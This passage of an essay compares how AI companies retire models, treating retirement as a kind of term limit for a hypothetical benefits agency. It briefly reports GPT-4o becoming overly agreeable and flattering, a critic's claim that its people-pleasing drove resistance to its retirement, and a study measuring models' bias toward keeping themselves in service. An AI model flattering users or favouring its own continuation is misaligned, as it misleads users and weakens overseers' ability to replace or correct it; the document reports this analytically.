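### Notice periods and what happens on the day

People use a model through a chat product such as ChatGPT or through an API, which lets an organisation's own software send requests to the model. The benefits agency would use an API, and the companies publish how much notice they give API customers before retiring a model.

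OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model and three months for specialised variants. It may withdraw preview models with about two weeks' notice, and it can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. OpenAI doesn't always seem to give the full six months. For the last dated versions of GPT-4o, it lists a notice date of 14 October 2026 and a shutdown date of 14 January 2027, three months later. Perhaps it counts these as specialised variants, but it gave the dated version of GPT-5 six months.

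Anthropic gives users at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, according to its *Model deprecations* page. Users of Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 had about six months, but the five announcements between December 2025 and September 2026 each gave 60 to 62 days. Anthropic also publishes an earliest retirement date for each model in service, such as 5 February 2027 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Google also lists earliest possible dates, according to TecAdmin (2026), a site for system administrators that collected the three companies' schedules in mid-November.

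The companies differ in what happens to customers who don't switch models before the retirement date. At OpenAI and Anthropic, requests to a retired model fail. Google planned to reroute requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models from 1 December 2026. Rerouting keeps the customer's software working but changes the answers, speed and cost. Inside ChatGPT, OpenAI also continues old conversations on a newer model (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

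Rerouting is convenient for a person asking for recipes, but an error message would be better for the benefits agency. Staff would notice failed requests within minutes, and the wind-down rules described earlier would apply. If the supplier rerouted the requests instead, a model that nobody at the agency had examined would immediately start refusing claims.

All of these dates protect customers from losing a model too early, whereas a term limit sets the latest day an incumbent may stay. The companies' policies don't require them to retire any model, and OpenAI may let some customers pay for dedicated capacity to keep using one after its shutdown date. A model can also have different retirement dates on different platforms. Amazon and Google Cloud, for example, sell access to Claude models and set their own schedules.

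### How long models last

The date in a model's name is usually its release date or a few days earlier, so readers can use it to work out how long the model stays in service.

| OpenAI model | Months in ChatGPT | Months in the API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21 | 29 (August 2024 version) |
| o3 | 16 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | No end date yet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5½ | No end date yet |

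For models not yet retired, the table counts up to the announced end date. The GPT-5.5 figure runs from its release on 23 April 2026 to its removal on 14 October, according to Дорошенко's *OpenAI відправляє GPT-5.5 «на пенсію» через пів року після релізу*. GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

OpenAI now retires models from ChatGPT much sooner than it used to, while organisations that build software on its API still get more than a year with a model. GPT-5.1 will be available in the API for about four times as long as it was in ChatGPT. The difference makes sense because replacing a model in a company's software takes more work than choosing another one from a menu.

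Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 lasted 22 months from the date in its name, Opus 4 lasted 13, and Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 lasted 12 each. For its newer models, Anthropic lists earliest possible retirement dates about a year after release. Actual retirements have come close to these dates. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 on its earliest date, 5 August 2026, and Opus 4 a month after its own.

More retirements were due in late 2026. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a tentative date of 30 November, 14 months after its release. OpenAI planned to remove GPT-5 and o3 from its API on 11 December and had not changed that date as of 1 December, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). It also planned to remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December. Infobae's *ChatGPT se renueva* (2026) reported on 26 November that hundreds of posts had asked OpenAI to keep GPT-5.6, and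 that the date had not changed.

When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6's retirement, it wrote, "We'll generally continue to retire models that are two generations back," according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*. OpenAI said this frees computing capacity so more people can use its more capable models.

This is the nearest thing to a term limit in the industry, but its length depends on how fast OpenAI releases models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, followed by GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and, in mid-November, GPT-6.2, or roughly one generation every ten weeks. A model that is removed about a month after its second successor's release is therefore available for around 24 weeks, which is almost exactly GPT-5.6's term. The term would fall to about 14 weeks if releases came twice as fast, and the model would stay indefinitely if they stopped.

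That last case matters most for lock-in, since a system is most likely to become permanent when nothing better is replacing it. Delaying a new model for good reasons would also lengthen the terms of older ones. Mediafax's *Anthropic pune frână lansării modelelor avansate de AI* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January to make time for safety changes. Under OpenAI's practice, a delay like that would probably give the older models another six weeks.

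OpenAI also decides what counts as a generation. GPT-5.6 is two generations behind GPT-6.2 only if GPT-6.1 doesn't count, but OpenAI was already recommending versions of GPT-6.1 to API customers in November.

The speed of retirement is not unreasonable in itself. The formula in the section on term length gave the benefits agency a best term of between 8.5 months and 3.4 years, depending on how seriously it takes a wrong refusal. API models that last 12 to 20 months fall inside that range. But the supplier sets those lifetimes without considering the agency's errors.

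### GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and some users became attached to its warm, flattering style. The company made a quick correction to the model and faced a long fight over retiring it.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and reversed the update on 29 April because the model had become too agreeable. That June, OpenAI also reversed an update to o4-mini after automated monitoring detected more flagged content. In both cases, the company restored the earlier version within days and did not need to retire the model. This supports the earlier point that replacing a model is a poor remedy for an error people have already found.

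The retirement went less smoothly:

- **August 2025:** OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and the company restored it for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Chief executive Sam Altman then promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, as TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026) recalls.
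- **29 January 2026:** OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users 15 days.
- **13 February 2026:** GPT-4o left ChatGPT, though business and education customers could keep it inside their own customised assistants until 3 April.
- **14 January 2027:** The last dated versions of GPT-4o are due to leave the API.

OpenAI (2026) said in its January announcement that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure may understate the model's popularity. After August 2025 only paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o, so if OpenAI counted everyone, most of the people counted could not have chosen it. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it, which is still probably too few to justify keeping a model running for everybody.

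OpenAI also justified going ahead by pointing to its newer models. Subscribers had told the company that they liked GPT-4o's warmth and needed more time to move their creative work. OpenAI says this feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which brought changes to personality and more control over tone. The company thus made the retirement acceptable partly by making the newer models more like GPT-4o.

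That is sensible product design, and warmth is not a mistake. But a successor can also inherit its predecessor's habits this way, besides through training data and stored memory. If users had liked GPT-4o because it agreed with them too much, the same process could have carried that fault forward. A critic quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model* went further and called the campaign to save GPT-4o evidence of the problem, saying the model was so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement.

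He may be right about some of them, though others had ordinary reasons, such as a writing routine that depended on the model. People defended GPT-4o without it having to plan for its own survival. Popular resistance has often enforced presidential term limits, but in this case the public pressure was to keep the model.

### Why companies retire models, and what replaces them

The companies give running costs and a simpler product range as their reasons for retiring models. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces an email in which the company says it wants to improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model. Neither company cites a fault in a particular model, although OpenAI's exception for safety concerns would allow it to retire a faulty one quickly.

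Term limits also ignore fault, but they apply equally to every holder, whereas retirement based on running costs favours cheaper models. A small, cheap model that misreads the rule on summer wages could stay in service for years, while a larger one that reads it correctly is retired after twelve months.

The replacement almost always comes from the same company. OpenAI and Anthropic each recommend one of their own newer models for every model they withdraw, and OpenAI suggests that customers ask its coding assistant to convert their software to the recommended model. An agency that followed this advice would let the old model's maker both choose the successor and install it.

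Models also help build their successors. Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones, according to Mediafax. The wait gives its staff time to catch obvious problems, but two weeks is unlikely to reveal the kind of error that goes unnoticed for years in a benefits office.

The two-state model described earlier gives a rough estimate of how long the misreading would last. Suppose the agency's supplier replaces its model every 14 months, as Anthropic planned to do with Sonnet 4.5, and each successor has a 90% chance of keeping the misreading. The misreading then lasts 140 months on average, or nearly twelve years and ten models. If the agency chose an unrelated model each time and this cut the chance to 50%, the average would be 28 months.

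A forced retirement makes it easier for an agency to switch supplier, since the agency has to test a new model anyway and can add a rival's to the same test at little extra cost. The agency decides whether to do this, and no outside body checks. No regulator sets the retirement date, approves the successor or hears objections.

Retiring a model can also undo a customer's correction to it. Some organisations fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, and OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions along with the model they came from. If the benefits agency had fine-tuned its model to stop misreading the rule, it would lose that correction on the shutdown date, and the successor might make the same mistake. OpenAI will also stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs through its self-service platform on 6 January 2027, so the agency would have to correct the next model in another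 way, such as by giving it clearer instructions.

### What users and researchers lose

The visible cost to API customers is the price of the new model. The recommended successor to GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for the text it reads and two and a half times as much for the text it writes, according to TecAdmin. If each claim at the benefits agency took 10,000 tokens (fragments of words) to read and 1,000 to write, a million claims a year would cost about $4,500 on GPT-5 mini and $15,000 on the successor. The increase would matter little to the agency, since either sum is far less than one caseworker's salary.

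Checking the successor takes more work. OpenAI advises customers to compare both models on typical requests before switching. One caseworker would need a year to write an answer key for 2,000 claims, so writing a new key for each model would be almost a permanent job.

The recommended replacement also kept changing. In June 2026 a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Clarification needed*, listed GPT-5.5 as the replacement for GPT-5. By 18 November OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol, and by 1 December GPT-6.2 Sol. A customer who started testing on the day of the notice would have evaluated a model that OpenAI no longer recommended by the deadline. GPT-5.5 still works in the API, so the testing would still be useful, but the customer would be closer to the next retirement than one who had moved to a newer model.

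People who use the chat products have less warning and no practical way of testing. According to TechRadar, some GPT-5.6 users complained on X and Reddit that newer models summarise too much, write worse or are far weaker at cybersecurity research. OpenAI's published figures don't show whether they are right. In the company's own tests, GPT-6.2 followed very difficult instructions 78.1% of the time, against 62.5% for GPT-6, according to unwire.hk's *ChatGPT 對話分頁換上 GPT-6.2 Sol 付費先用 舊模型 12 月 23 日退役* (2026). The other comparisons reported there are also with GPT-6, not with GPT-5.6, the model being retired.

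A renewal exam like the one described earlier would test the outgoing model and its successor on the same tasks, and both scores would be published, including for tasks on which the old model did better. The exam would probably not keep GPT-5.6 in service, since a modest advantage in writing may not justify the computing capacity, but users would know what they were giving up.

Retiring a model can stop researchers from repeating earlier work on it. Anthropic lists this drawback alongside risks to safety and to the welfare of the models themselves. For example, of the 23 models that Migliarini and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias towards keeping itself in service. Once it leaves Anthropic's API, anyone who wants to check that result will need special permission or a cloud platform that still offers the model. Anthropic lets researchers apply for continued access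 to some retired models, as its *Claude Platform* noted when Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 left the API in June. The company also preserves the weights and hopes to make old models publicly available again some day.

The same loss would affect the benefits agency's audits and appeals, which depend on rerunning old decisions. A supplier that keeps the weights in storage can help only if it is also willing to run them.

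### What frequent retirement makes plausible

Anthropic retired seven models from its API between January and August 2026, mostly with about two months' notice, and its customers moved to other models. This suggests that at least some organisations can replace a working AI system on schedule.

The evidence covers only hosted models, such as GPT-5, which OpenAI can shut off. OpenAI can't recall the two open-weight models it released in August 2025, because anyone can download and run them. Most of the customers who moved were replacing a tool inside their own software, and the companies don't publish how many had trouble. A benefits agency with a case memory, legal duties and a backlog of appeals would find the change harder, though nothing in the record suggests it would be impossible.

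A legislature should also plan for public resistance. Users have complained about the retirement of lesser-known models as well as famous chatbots. On OpenAI's developer forum, one customer asked the company to keep two old speech models because "familiar voices matter". The public might well defend a patient tutor or a companion for lonely people, though claimants are unlikely to campaign for a system that refuses their claims.

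User protests against the retirement of GPT-4o succeeded in August 2025, when OpenAI removed the model on the day its successor arrived, but failed in February 2026, after subscribers had been able to use both for six months. By then OpenAI had also changed the newer models and most users had already switched, so it is hard to say which of these made the difference. An agency could at least copy the overlap cheaply by letting people choose between the old and new systems for a few months, announcing the end date at the start, and publishing a comparison of the two.
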